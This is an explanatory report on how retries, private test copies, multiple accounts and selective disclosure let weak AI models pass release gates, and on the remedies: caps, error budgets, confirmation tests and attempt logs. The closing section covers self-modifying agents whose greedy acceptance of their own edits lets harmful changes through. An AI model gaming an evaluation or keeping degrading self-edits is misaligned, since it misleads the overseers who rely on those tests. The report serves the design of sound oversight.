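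The reassuring contest results therefore seem to hold for agents too when the test has thousands of items and the agent can't read them. Many release gates have far fewer items, and their developers can often see every failed answer. Those gates are more like *cua-speedrun* than like the large Kaggle competitions.

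## Submission caps, stricter thresholds and a second test

A few hundred items are too few to protect a gate against unlimited retries, so its operator needs to cap the number of attempts, raise the pass mark, or retest the chosen variant on unused items. All three reduce false passes, but they differ in how many good models they reject, how much extra testing they need and how easily a developer can get round them.

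### What a cap guarantees

If an unacceptable variant passes with probability a, a cap of K attempts keeps the chance of a false pass at or below K · a, by the union bound. The table gives the figures for independent attempts at the 200-item gate. A cap can also shut out developers whose variants meet the standard, and the last two columns show the chance that all their permitted attempts fail.

| Cap | False pass, 86% variants | All attempts fail, 92% variants | All attempts fail, 90% variants |
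|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 12% | 44% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 10 | 46% | almost 0% | 0.03% |

Raising the cap from one attempt to three adds 11 percentage points to the chance of a false pass and lets nearly every developer with 92% variants pass. Raising it from three to ten adds another 29 points and mostly helps borderline variants. A cap of about three looks reasonable for this gate, unless nearly all submitted variants are bad.

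A cap on each submitter's attempts does not limit the total number of lucky passes across all submitters. If 200 developers each submit one 86% variant, 12 of them pass on average. Nakago (2026), in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, describes this effect in a 50-problem mathematics contest on Kaggle, where some entries had more erratic scores and a lower average than others. Nakago estimates that if 200 teams submit the erratic kind, about four will reach 45 points, and a steadier entry with a higher average then has almost no chance of winning.

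### The Baidu case

The best-known breach of a cap was in the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest that scored entries on its own test server. In May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had exceeded the limit of two submissions a week by creating several accounts. It identified the group in a second notice, on 2 June, as a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu.

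According to ImageNet, the team used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The submission limit would have allowed about 48 in that period. The team made more than 40 of the submissions within five days in March. The organisers said this gave the team two unfair advantages. It could pick the best of many very similar solutions by test score (best-of-n selection), and it could use the test data to decide which methods to develop further (learning from feedback).

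The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with others'. They also worried that new entries from Baidu would build on those results, so they asked the team not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake and added a note to its research paper.

Ren Wu, who had signed the apology, later defended the number of submissions. The rule read "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week", and Wu took "you" to mean each person. On that reading, the paper's five authors could have made about 260 submissions. The blog post *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes this defence and finds it fairly weak. The defence also doesn't explain why five people needed 30 accounts. Still, a cap needs to define who counts as one submitter, and this rule didn't do so clearly.

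### Current limits

Contest organisers now set very different submission caps. The European Space Agency allowed three submissions a day in two contests it ran on Kaggle in 2025, described in *Fake or Real* (2025) and *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025). The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence also has a track for AI models on Kaggle, and its *AI Models Track Rules Format* (2026) limits each entry to 50 submissions per problem in total.

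A contest on AIcrowd cut its daily submission cap from 50 to 10 for its second phase, which closed in October 2026. *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specifies that team members share one allowance, which rules out Wu's reading. For the first week, up to ten failed submissions a day didn't count, so that teams could fix technical faults without losing attempts. A release gate could make the same exception for crashes, as long as the submitter learns nothing about the variant's score.

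The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face-recognition software, is much stricter. It allows one submission every four months on its main tracks, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* page (2016, last updated April 2025).

The next table applies these rules to the 200-item gate, where a false pass becomes more likely than not at the twelfth attempt. It doesn't estimate error rates in the contests, which use other tests and mostly rank entries by score.

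| Cap | When a developer could make a twelfth attempt |
|---|---|
| 50 in total | Immediately |
| 10 a day | Second day |
| 3 a day | Fourth day |
| 2 a week | Sixth week |
| 1 every four months | After 44 months |

A daily cap therefore does little to reduce the role of luck over a contest that lasts for months. It mainly slows learning from feedback and limits the organiser's computing costs.

Leaderboards for AI agents and general-purpose models have less uniform rules. SWE-bench has a multimodal benchmark of software tasks that include images. Its guide, *Submit to Multimodal Leaderboard*, describes a quota on test submissions "to prevent abuse", but the organisers will raise it on request. The leaderboard page for GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, states no cap on submissions and shows only the best run. One entry from June 2026 has "v22" in its name, which suggests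 many earlier versions, though not necessarily 22 submissions.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, chooses which models to test for its verified leaderboard. It publishes the result of a single run, costing at most $10,000, and tells developers that its evaluations are not a tool for repeated improvement. It may test one model at several reasoning levels. If a submitter manipulates results, the foundation can remove the results, announce the removal, and permanently bar the submitter.

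### Several accounts and private copies

A cap on submissions fails if one developer can use several accounts. Thirty accounts with one attempt each would give a developer with 86% variants an 84% chance of a false pass. Organisers can't always detect this. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025), a review of several image-recognition contests, mentions some evidence that competitors used multiple accounts to evade the limits, but the organisers couldn't prove it and took no action.

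NIST checks identities before it accepts any software. It requires a signed agreement, an email address belonging to the organisation and a substantial website (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*). These requirements make extra identities harder to create, though a company with several subsidiaries might still qualify more than once. Extra identities are less of a problem for release gates, because a regulator or an internal safety team usually knows whose model it is testing.

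Private copies of the gate are harder to prevent. A developer who knows what kind of items the gate uses can write 200 similar ones, test any number of variants on them and submit only the best one. The cap's remaining effect depends on whether the copy contains the official items.

If the official items are public, the cap has almost no effect. A developer can test 27 of the 86% variants privately, with an 81% chance that at least one passes, and then submit one that passed. It will pass again if it gives the same answers. Developers can do this on their own computers for most versions of SWE-bench, but SWE-bench scores the multimodal version only through its own service.

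If the official items are secret and different, luck on the private copy doesn't carry over. The winner of the 27 private tests has only a 6% chance of passing its one official attempt. The developer also can't learn which official items a variant missed. In this case the private copy serves as a screening test, and the cap still limits retries on the official one. The 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, works this way. ARC Prize gives entrants software to test their agents on public games as often as they like, but each score on the hidden games uses one of their limited daily submissions.

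Even then, a developer can use the copy to tune a variant to the style of the test, and that advantage carries over to secret items of the same style. But a large gap between public and secret scores can reveal tuning to the particular public items. For outside submissions to its verified leaderboard, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the public and secret scores are within 3 percentage points of each other for ARC-AGI-2, or 15 for ARC-AGI-3.

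### Dividing an error budget

An operator can also allow many attempts but make each one harder to pass. The operator chooses an error budget d, the total chance of a false pass it will tolerate, and then gives each attempt a share of it. If the shares add up to at most d, the familywise error rate is also at most d, by the union bound.

If the maximum number of attempts K is known, the simplest way to divide a total false-pass budget d is to give each attempt d/K. A budget of 5% over 27 attempts, the number of private Meta variants that researchers counted on Chatbot Arena, allows each attempt a false-pass rate of 0.05/27, or about 0.185%. Assuming the attempts are independent would raise this only to 0.190%, so using the union bound makes the limit only slightly stricter here.

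On the 200-item gate, an 86% variant scores at least 185 about 0.33% of the time and at least 186 about 0.15% of the time, so the pass mark has to rise from 180 to 186. This lowers a 92% variant's chance of passing an attempt from 88% to 36%. Restoring that chance to 88% while keeping the stricter error rate would require about 460 items per attempt.

These figures apply to 86% variants, not to every variant below the 90% standard. A variant at 89.9% also falls short of the standard but passes far more often. To hold the error rate at 0.19% for such variants too, the pass mark would have to be 192, and a 92% variant would then pass about 2% of the time. An operator therefore has to specify how bad a variant must be before the guarantee covers it, or run a much larger test.

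Often nobody knows in advance how many attempts there will be. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give one schedule that works for any number, in which attempt k gets

d / [k(k + 1)].

Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the shares add up to

d · [(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …] = d.

Each negative term cancels the positive term after it. After K attempts the schedule has used d · K/(K + 1), so the total never exceeds d however many attempts the developer makes.

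| Attempt | Share of a 5% budget | Pass mark out of 200 | Chance that a 92% variant passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 182 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 184 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 185 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.045% | 188 | 18% |
| 27 | 0.0066% | 190 | 7% |

Compared with an equal split over 27 attempts, this schedule sets more lenient thresholds for the first four attempts and stricter ones afterwards, which suits a developer who expects to pass early. It has the same form as the rising pass mark that McManus and Ludka proposed for people who retake medical exams. If the maximum number of attempts is known, a less steep schedule gives attempt k a share proportional to 1/k. With 27 attempts, the first would get 1.3% and the last 0.05%.

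The guarantee holds even if attempts aren't independent, as long as an unacceptable variant's chance of passing, given everything the developer has already seen, stays within its share. Using fresh items for each attempt meets this condition. By the earlier counting argument, reusing items is also safe with one-bit feedback if testing stops at the first pass and the operator fixes the shares in advance.

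Wu and colleagues also require the operator to reserve each share before anyone sees the results and to count it as used even if the attempt fails or stops halfway. A restart must not reset the count. Without these rules, a developer could abandon attempts that were going badly and get those shares back.

A strict error budget is most likely to block small improvements. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a new version that beats the incumbent in 55% of comparisons, using at most 512 comparisons. Their test accepts it 29% of the time when the permitted error rate is 5%, but only 5% of the time when the rate is reduced to the tenth attempt's share of the budget. No test limited to 512 comparisons could accept it more than 15% of the time at that reduced rate. More comparisons would help, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the permitted error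 rate.

### Screening, then confirming on fresh data

Every attempt uses up part of an error budget, including attempts with variants that the developer will never release. A two-stage test avoids this. The developer screens as many variants as it likes on one set of items, picks one, and submits only that variant to a second test on items not used in the choice. Only the second score decides whether the variant passes.

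To see why this removes selection bias, write variant i's true score as T_i and its second-test score as T_i + e_i, where e_i is the luck of the second set. Let J be the variant chosen in screening. Its average second score is

E[T_J + e_J] = E[T_J] + E[e_J] = E[T_J].

The last step is valid because J depends only on the first set, so the luck of the second set still averages zero for the chosen variant.

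If 27 variants are all at 86%, the top scorer in screening averages about 181 there but only 172 on a fresh set. The second test therefore cuts the chance of a false pass from 81% to 6%.

The two-stage test is also more likely to pass a good variant than dividing the budget is. Suppose 26 of the variants are at 86% and one is at 92%. With one confirmation and a 5% budget, the pass mark only has to be 181. The good variant comes top in screening about 73% of the time and, if chosen, passes confirmation 82% of the time, so it passes both stages in about 60% of cases. If the budget is split over all 27 attempts instead, it passes in 36% of cases. The two-stage test requires one more set of 200 items.

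Wu and colleagues ran a small version of this with an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they trained several new versions, screened them on one set of images, and ran a confirmation test comparing the best one with the incumbent on 25,000 draws from another set. The first round's winner led the incumbent by 11.7 percentage points in screening and 11.9 in confirmation, so they adopted it. The second round's winner led by 0.4 points in screening but trailed by 0.02 in confirmation, so they kept the incumbent.

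Contests have made similar changes. By 2024, about 10,000 scores had come from the same 100 private ARC-AGI tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). For its 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) based the live standings on a "semi-private" set and reported scores on the private set once, after submissions closed. Teams also had to publish their solutions before seeing their final scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, or about ten per team. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* keeps the two separate sets for 2026.

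On Arena, a privately tested model keeps a preliminary score until it has enough new votes. This rule is a weaker form of confirmation, especially if the old votes still count.

### When confirmation becomes another search

A second test no longer protects against false passes if a developer can repeat it until something passes. Even with fresh items each time, the chance of a false pass grows with each repeat, as it does with ordinary retries. If the developer sees the scores and reuses the same confirmation items, the second set becomes another screening set.

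Confirmations therefore need their own cap or error budget, while screening attempts can stay unlimited. Splitting a 5% error budget evenly over three confirmations allows each one a 1.7% error rate, which puts the pass mark at 183. At that mark, a variant with a true success rate of 92% passes each confirmation 66% of the time.

Entrants in an AIcrowd contest complained in a forum thread, *Submission rules*, that organisers would score all their submissions on the full test set for the final ranking, even though 60% of that set had already been used for public scores. One entrant called each submission "basically a lottery ticket", since a team needed only one of 200 to score well by chance.

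The organisers of another contest had planned to show entrants their private scores before the deadline and let them choose their best solution. They dropped the plan in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, a notice on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because it would favour people with many different entries. Entrants instead had to pick up to five systems without seeing those scores. The European Space Agency's Kaggle contests allow up to two. With the 86% variants, two final picks would give a 12% chance of a false pass and five would give 27%.

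### Rejected lots and paid attempts

Factories faced the same problem long before AI developers did. A buyer who inspects a random sample from each lot of goods will sometimes accept a bad lot by chance, and a supplier can exploit this by resubmitting a rejected lot unchanged. MIL-STD-105, a sampling standard that the US military used for decades, let suppliers resubmit a rejected lot only after they had re-examined every unit and removed or repaired the defective ones. The buyer could also require tighter inspection of the resubmitted lot. If two of five consecutive lots failed, tighter inspection applied to later lots too. Resubmitted lots were left out of this count, so a supplier couldn't use successful resubmissions to hide a poor record.

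This rule allows a retry when the product has changed. It is harder to apply to an AI model because a developer can't remove individual faulty units. The nearest equivalent is to require a diagnosis of the failure and evidence that the new variant fixes it, then test on fresh items. Changing the random seed wouldn't qualify, and a repair that only makes the model answer the failed items correctly shouldn't either. Fresh items would help to expose such a repair.

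An operator could also charge a fee f for each attempt. If a pass is worth V to the developer, another attempt is worth making only if the chance of passing times V exceeds f. That means a fee below 0.06V for the 86% variant and below 0.88V for the 92% variant. Any fee between the two would discourage the developer of the 86% variant without stopping the developer of the 92% variant. On average, a developer would pay about 17 fees to get the 86% variant through and 1.1 for the 92% variant.

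A deposit that the developer gets back after a pass separates the two variants further. The 86% variant is worth submitting only if the deposit is below 0.064V, but the 92% variant is worth submitting even with a deposit of 7V, at least for a developer who can afford to lose it.

Both calculations assume that developers know how good their variants are, but developers often submit a variant to find out. The fee also has to grow with the value of a pass. If releasing a model were worth $100 million, a fee under $6 million would not deter the developer of the 86% variant, while a university team might be unable to pay even a small fraction of that. An operator that keeps the fees would profit from allowing more attempts, so the money would be better spent on writing new test items.

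### What each remedy fixes

| Remedy | Luck | Learning from feedback | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission cap | Limits it for each submitter | Limits it | Doesn't reveal them |
| Error budget | Keeps it within a chosen total | Needs fresh items or one-bit feedback | Doesn't reveal them |
| Confirmation on fresh items | Removes selection bias; chance of a lucky pass remains | Removes the benefit of fitting the old items | Reveals them only if the second test measures something new |
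| Repair before resubmission | Discourages unchanged retries | Needs fresh items | Helps only if the diagnosis looks beyond the gate |
| Fee or deposit | Discourages weak attempts | Makes feedback more expensive | Doesn't reveal them |

Confirmation with a strict limit on repeats is the most effective protection against lucky passes and against developers learning from repeated results, and it leaves them free to experiment. The Ladder, which reports only clear improvements, could limit what they learn from the screening set. Catching flaws that the first test misses requires a different kind of second test, because more items of the same kind would only confirm a flawed variant's high score. Different tasks, different graders or a trial in ordinary use could catch such flaws, even if the second test were smaller and noisier than the first.

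## Records of every attempt

A record of every attempt lets other people correct for retries even when no cap limited them. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 186 on the 200-item gate. An 86% variant scores that high on about 0.15% of attempts. By the union bound, the chance that at least one such variant scores that high is at most 1.5% over ten attempts and 15% over a hundred. A customer who tolerates a 5% chance of a false pass could accept the score after up to 33 attempts, and a regulator could apply a stricter limit to the same record. Both need to know the number of attempts to make this correction. The earlier failures are also evidence about the pool that the model came from.

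### What an attempt log needs

An attempt log is a record of every attempt that the submitter can't edit. To be usable, it needs at least the following.

| Entry | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Serial number, issued before the test starts | Whether any attempts are missing |
| Fingerprint of the variant | Whether the developer released the version it tested |
| What changed since the last attempt | Whether the developer repaired the model or only tried again |
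| Versions of the items and grader, and the pass mark | Whether two results are comparable |
| Outcome and score | How close the failures came |
| Feedback given to the submitter | Whether a simple count is enough to correct the result |
| Withdrawals and crashes, with time and cause | Whether the developer abandoned attempts that were going badly |

The fingerprint can be a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's files and settings. Any change to the files gives a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the code. The fingerprint should cover the model's weights, the system prompt and any safety filters, since changing any of these can change the test result. If the developer compresses the model after the test, the code will no longer match, and the developer has to explain the difference or test again.

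A log that omits withdrawn tests can leave out most of a developer's attempts. Suppose the developer of a variant with 86% accuracy can watch the score as the test runs, and abandons any attempt with fewer than 90 correct answers after the first 100 items. The developer will abandon about 84% of attempts, so a log of finished tests alone would include roughly one attempt in six.

The feedback entry is needed because correcting for the number of attempts isn't enough if the developer saw its scores and kept using the same items.

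Somebody other than the submitter has to keep the log and should also control the test. If developers can run the official test items on their own computers, they can log only the variants they already know will pass. The log keeper can prevent this by issuing a serial number before releasing the items or running the model.

### Why voluntary disclosure fails

When readers know how many tests were run, developers will publish their failures without being forced to, because readers assume the worst about missing results. If a developer is known to have run ten tests and shows six passes, readers can infer that the other four went badly. Any developer whose hidden results are better than readers assume gains by revealing them, so eventually only those with the worst results stay silent, a process economists call unravelling.

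When the number of tests is private, a receiver can't tell whether the sender has disclosed every result. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a sender who can prove each result but can't prove that there are no others. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) likewise assumes that the receiver learns of an extra experiment only if the sender discloses its outcome. It distinguishes the naive belief of a receiver who takes the disclosed results at face value from the belief of one who suspects that others are missing.

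The difference can be large. Suppose half of developers have only 86% variants and the other half have only 92% variants. Within each group, half attempt the 200-item gate once and half attempt it up to twenty times, with fresh items each time. Each developer shows at most one pass.

| What the reader knows | Chance that a passing variant is a 92% one |
|---|---|
| The developer made one attempt | 94% |
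| The developer was prepared to make twenty | 58% |
| Nothing about the number of attempts | 71% |

Developers who tested only once are at a disadvantage when readers can't tell how many attempts were made. Saying so doesn't help, because developers who retried can make the same claim. A trustworthy log would let those who tested once prove it. Readers would then suspect anyone who kept their log closed, which could again push more developers to disclose. Voluntary disclosure might therefore be enough, provided that every official attempt has to be recorded in the log.

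Collecting more data doesn't prevent selective reporting. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the sender has so much data that chance plays no part, but the receiver doesn't know how much the sender has. For example, a developer who runs a variant with an 86% success rate 1,000 times might have 860 successes and 140 failures. If the developer hides 45 of the failures, the remaining 955 results are all genuine but show a 90% success rate. A reader who knew there were 1,000 results would notice that 45 were missing.

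People don't always allow for the way the evidence they see was selected. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory experiment in which an informed sender chose which pieces of verifiable evidence to show a receiver. They found that showing an unrepresentative selection often caused more distortion than showing too little. The 2024 version also reports that some receivers partly neglected the sender's selection. A minority of senders disclosed more than the theory predicts.

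### When hidden tests can still persuade

Evidence can still have value when some tests are hidden. In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) study an agent who runs imperfect tests one after another, at a cost, and can hide unfavourable results from a decision maker who never sees how many tests were run. They show that if the tests are precise enough, the agent can persuade the decision maker by revealing enough favourable results. But if the agent can present only a limited number of results, persuasion is impossible when the agent has too much at stake.

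A simplified example shows why. A developer has one model, which is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. Each test costs $1 million, uses fresh items and gives the right answer 90% of the time. Approval is worth $100 million to the developer whether or not the model is acceptable. The regulator never sees the failures and approves the model after seeing a set number of passes.

An unacceptable model passes one test in ten, so each pass costs $10 million on average, and ten passes cost $100 million, the same amount that approval is worth. A developer who needs ten passes or fewer will therefore keep testing however many tests the model fails, as long as there is any chance that the model is acceptable. If the regulator requires more than ten passes, the developer's best plan is to give up if failures outnumber passes by two while more than ten passes are still needed, and to keep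 testing without giving up once only ten remain.

| Passes required | Chance that an unacceptable model gets them | Chance that an approved model is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 50% |
| 11 | 19% | 84% |
| 12 | 4.4% | 96% |
| 13 | 1.1% | 99% |
| 15 | 0.09% | 99.9% |

The last ten passes are not evidence that the model is acceptable, because the developer would pay for them whether or not it was. The evidence comes from the few passes before them, which a developer with an unacceptable model would rarely get before giving up. If the regulator could look at only ten results, even ten passes would not convince it. If approval were worth $1 billion, the developer would have to show more than a hundred passes, and if tests were free, no number would be enough. Hidden testing is therefore least informative when the gate is cheap and automated and passing it is worth a lot.

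In *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the sender design each experiment and choose which outcomes to reveal. They compare private with public experiments, focusing on equilibria (stable combinations of strategies) that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone. In all of these, the receiver gets better information when experiments are private, and the sender persuades less often. Decisions also improve as the sender's stakes rise, which seems to contradict Felgenhauer and Schulte.

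The freedom to design the test probably explains the difference. In the example, a developer whose model failed would not pay $1 million for another try if an unacceptable model had less than a 1% chance of passing, because that chance would be worth less than the try costs. A single pass on such a test would be convincing even though failures are hidden. With $1 billion at stake, the chance would have to be below 0.1%, so the developer would need a stricter test and the regulator would learn more from it. Most release gates don't work this way, because the developer has to take the test as it is.

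### When openness leads to less testing

Even with a complete record, the developer still has influence, because they decide when to stop. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) analyses this case. In its model, an informer pays for research and gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. An evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. All results are public and truthful.

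Suppose 30% of models are good and the evaluator will approve any model that is at least 50% likely to be good. If research is free and the evaluator can only accept or reject what it is offered, the developer keeps testing until the evidence puts the model's chance of being good at 50%, then asks for approval. By Henry and Ottaviani's formula, 30/50, or 60%, of models reach that point. The evaluator approves all the good models and an equal number of bad ones, even though it reads every record correctly. An evaluator that commits in advance to a much higher standard would approve only the good 30%.

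When research is expensive, the developer gives up too early from society's point of view, and a stricter standard makes it give up even earlier. Henry and Ottaviani find that above a certain research cost, society does better if the evaluator can only accept or reject the developer's request than if it sets the standard in advance. Social welfare here includes the developer's profits as well as the evaluator's gains and losses. They also show that an evaluator who commits to a standard in advance should choose a more lenient one than it would insist on case by case, because the lower standard encourages research and leaves both sides better off.

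*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares open and hidden testing. A company can test a product for free until a deadline, after which a regulator keeps it on the market or withdraws it. Both want to keep safe products and withdraw unsafe ones, but the regulator requires a higher probability of safety to keep a product. Tests sometimes produce conclusive evidence, and the longer they produce none, the less safe the product looks. If testing is hidden, the company can reveal either its whole testing history or nothing.

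In an example that fits these assumptions, a product is 80% likely to be safe at the start and the regulator wants at least 70%. Over a year of testing, conclusive evidence turns up for 86% of safe products and 63% of unsafe ones. If the year's testing finds none, the probability that the product is safe falls to 60%. The table gives the results for a company that would be satisfied with 40% and for one that would want 55%.

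| Company's own standard | Testing | Unsafe and kept | Safe but withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Open | 11.7% | 0% |
| 40% | Hidden | 7.4% | 0% |
| 55% | Open | 0% | 10.8% |
| 55% | Hidden | 7.4% | 0% |

If testing is open, the company with the 40% standard stops after about six and a half months, when the probability of safety has dropped to 70%. If it continued without finding conclusive evidence, the regulator would withdraw a product that the company still wants to sell. If testing is hidden, the company continues for the full year and reports only proof of danger. The regulator is better off, because it learns about dangers that the company would not have looked for under open testing. The company with the 55% standard would test for the full year either way, so hiding its results only deprives the regulator of information. A regulator with a 70% standard considers keeping an unsafe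 product 2.3 times as bad as withdrawing a safe one, so it prefers open testing for this second company.

Trial registries are public databases in which companies list their trials and report the outcomes. Herresthal expects them to improve decisions when the company and the regulator have similar standards, and to harm both parties when their standards are far apart. Her prediction concerns safety studies of drugs already on the market, which companies often fail to carry out or to publish in full.

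Hidden testing has an advantage over open testing only if the regulator keeps the product when the company reports nothing. If the regulator treats silence as a bad sign, the two give the same results. The advantage also disappears if the company wants to keep the product however dangerous it is. In the main version of the model, the regulator gains only if it was inclined to keep the product before any testing. A release gate usually starts from the opposite position, blocking release until the evaluation is passed. Herresthal does find that hidden testing can help from that starting position if evidence builds up gradually, but only when the company's standard is low enough and the regulator's isn't too high.

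She also considers a compromise in which the regulator sees the full history with some probability. For the company with the 40% standard, her formula gives a best probability of about 49%, just low enough for the company to continue testing. The regulator would then keep unsafe products 3.8% of the time and withdraw safe ones 5.3% of the time, a result it prefers to either full secrecy or full openness. The equivalent for an attempt log would be a keeper who records every attempt but shows the file to the regulator at random.

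### Retesting at Barr Laboratories

In 1993, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey considered, in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, how a generic drug maker handled test results outside the permitted range. The government argued that a batch fails after one such result unless the firm shows the result is invalid. Barr argued that a batch fails only if further tests confirm the problem. The judge found the government's view extreme, since one bad result in a million tablets would fail a batch, but also rejected Barr's practice.

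When Barr's laboratory could not explain a failure, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the average was within the limits. The court ruled that Barr could not rely on this procedure. The amount of retesting needed depends on the history of the batch and the product, and a firm has to set a stopping point beforehand. The court suggested that seven passes out of eight might overcome an unexplained failure, but not five out of six.

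Discarding a failed attempt can make the evidence that a batch is sound look much stronger than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound batch passes each test 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, with independent errors. Two passes multiply the odds that the batch is sound by 9. Including one failure reduces that multiplier to about 1.3. With seven passes and one failure, the multiplier is about 310.

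The court also dealt with a firm's use of studies of past batches to show that its manufacturing process is reliable. The firm may leave out a result only if an investigation has traced it to a mistake by an analyst or operator. If later passes only cast doubt on a failing result, the firm has to keep that result in the study. The study should include every batch from the chosen period, and the firm has to explain any gaps. The serial numbers in an attempt log would similarly show whether any attempts are missing.

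A consent order approved by the same judge went further for products that Barr wanted to reintroduce. The trade publication Pink Sheet reports that Barr had to send the FDA each product's failing results for two years after the agency approved that product's validation. Barr could leave out a result only if it was due to a clearly documented laboratory error, so it had to report failures whose cause was uncertain.

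Under the FDA's nonbinding guidance on retesting, an analyst who spills a solution should record the accident immediately, and should not finish a test they expect to invalidate later. Otherwise, the analyst could wait for the result and report the spill only if the batch failed. An AI developer could likewise report a software fault only if the model failed the evaluation, so developers should be required to log known faults before they see the score.

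A firm can sometimes release a batch after recording a failed test. In one of the FDA's examples, the permitted range is 90% to 110% of the stated dose, the first result is 89.5%, and seven retests are all close to 99%. If a full investigation finds nothing wrong with the batch, the firm may release it, but must keep the first result on record and consider it when making the decision.

### Failed studies of generic drugs

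Before approving a generic drug, the FDA wants evidence that the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent as the original. Companies sometimes ran several of these bioequivalence studies and generally submitted only one that succeeded. The agency usually didn't know about the others.

A rule published in the Federal Register (2009) ended this practice. Since July 2009, a company has had to submit a complete report of each study it relies on and at least a summary of every other bioequivalence study of the same formulation. The FDA can refuse to consider an application that leaves one out. After approval, companies must continue to report these studies in their annual reports.

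The agency's main reason was that a failed study could change its decision about the drug. It acknowledged that failure doesn't always mean the drug is different, since a study may have too few participants. It also said that it knew of no harm to public health from the missing studies, so the case for the rule was that regulators can't judge a product properly from a selection of the evidence.

The FDA had to decide which studies counted. Its 2003 proposal referred companies to technical guidelines on manufacturing changes, which many commenters found unclear. The final rule instead covers studies of the formulation submitted for approval and of any others with minor differences that are "similar enough to be relevant" to the decision. Some commenters feared that extra paperwork would slow approvals. The agency answered that it had limited the requirement to the same formulation partly to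 keep the burden down.

### Logging attempts on AI models

Anthropic disclosed that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 got a poor result from an outside evaluator. An attempt log would list such a result in order with those of every other snapshot submitted to the same test, and the fingerprints would show whether the final version was among them. There are several objections to requiring such a log for every release gate.

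Confidentiality is the easiest concern to address. A record keeper can hold the full log and publish only the number of attempts, their outcomes and the fingerprint of the released model. If competitors could learn about unfinished work from the number of attempts, the keeper can wait until release to publish it. Under the generic-drug rule, regulators similarly receive information that the public need not see. But customers who can't see the full log have to trust the keeper, so it matters who appoints and pays the keeper.

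The concern that logging discourages early testing is more serious, and Henry and Ottaviani's and Herresthal's models both support it. Developers may avoid a dangerous-capability test if a bad result will stay on the model's record permanently. One answer is to log only attempts at the official gate, not exploratory tests on the developer's own items. Developers could then experiment without creating a permanent record, but they could also choose not to disclose a danger they find. A separate duty to report serious findings from any test would cover that case.

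If the log leaves out in-house trials, a developer that already has the official items could make any number of private attempts and log only one. Inspectors would then have to trust the developer, unless they could compare the log with the company's computing records. The FDA had this kind of access at Barr, where its investigators examined the plants repeatedly over several years.

What counts as one attempt is partly a matter of convenience. A developer could call ten nearly identical checkpoints one model, or present a rerun as the completion of an earlier test. The simplest rule is to log every submission, including reruns, and record how the variants are related, so that readers can make their own corrections. Crashed runs should also get a serial number, even if they don't count towards a cap. Treating all submissions as independent is usually the cautious choice, though Yang and Chen's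 estimates for related models show that the right correction can be considerably smaller.

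## Systems that test their own modifications

Some AI agents now propose changes to their own prompts, tools or code and test those changes themselves. The agent compares the changed version with the current one, keeps the change if it passes, and starts the next round from whichever version it kept. Each round is an attempt to pass a gate, and one run may contain hundreds. A developer usually stops once a variant passes, but the agent continues, so an accepted change becomes part of the version that every later proposal has to beat.

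### Small losses that add up

The same problem arises more slowly in medical software, whose makers keep updating it after approval. In 2021, Feng, Emerson and Simon studied policies for approving such updates. They were concerned about bio-creep, a gradual deterioration through updates that each met the approval rules.

Bio-creep can happen even if every test is perfectly accurate. Suppose a regulator lets a company replace its model with any version that is at most 1 point less accurate than the current one. Some allowance is reasonable, since no test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. If the original is right 92% of the time and each of ten updates loses 1 point, the rule permits all ten, and the last version is right only 82% of the time. Comparing each update with the original as well as the current version would block the second update, which is 2 points below the original.

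### Keeping every change that scores higher

A noisy test lets in harmful changes even when it makes no allowance for them. Most self-improving agents use what ZayxShawn calls greedy acceptance, which keeps a change whenever it scores higher than the current version on a small, fixed set of items.

Suppose the set has 40 items, and the two versions get different results on ten of them. If the change is useless, each of those ten is equally likely to favour either version. The changed version then scores higher 38% of the time, lower 38%, and the same 25%. Greedy acceptance therefore has a false-pass rate of 38%, and an agent that tries 100 useless changes will keep about 38 of them. Harmful changes also get through. If each of the ten items has a 60% chance of favouring the current version, the change lowers true accuracy by 5 points, but the changed version still scores higher 17% of the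 time.

These rates are realistic. *Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) reports experiments in which greedy acceptance kept 40% of edits that changed nothing.

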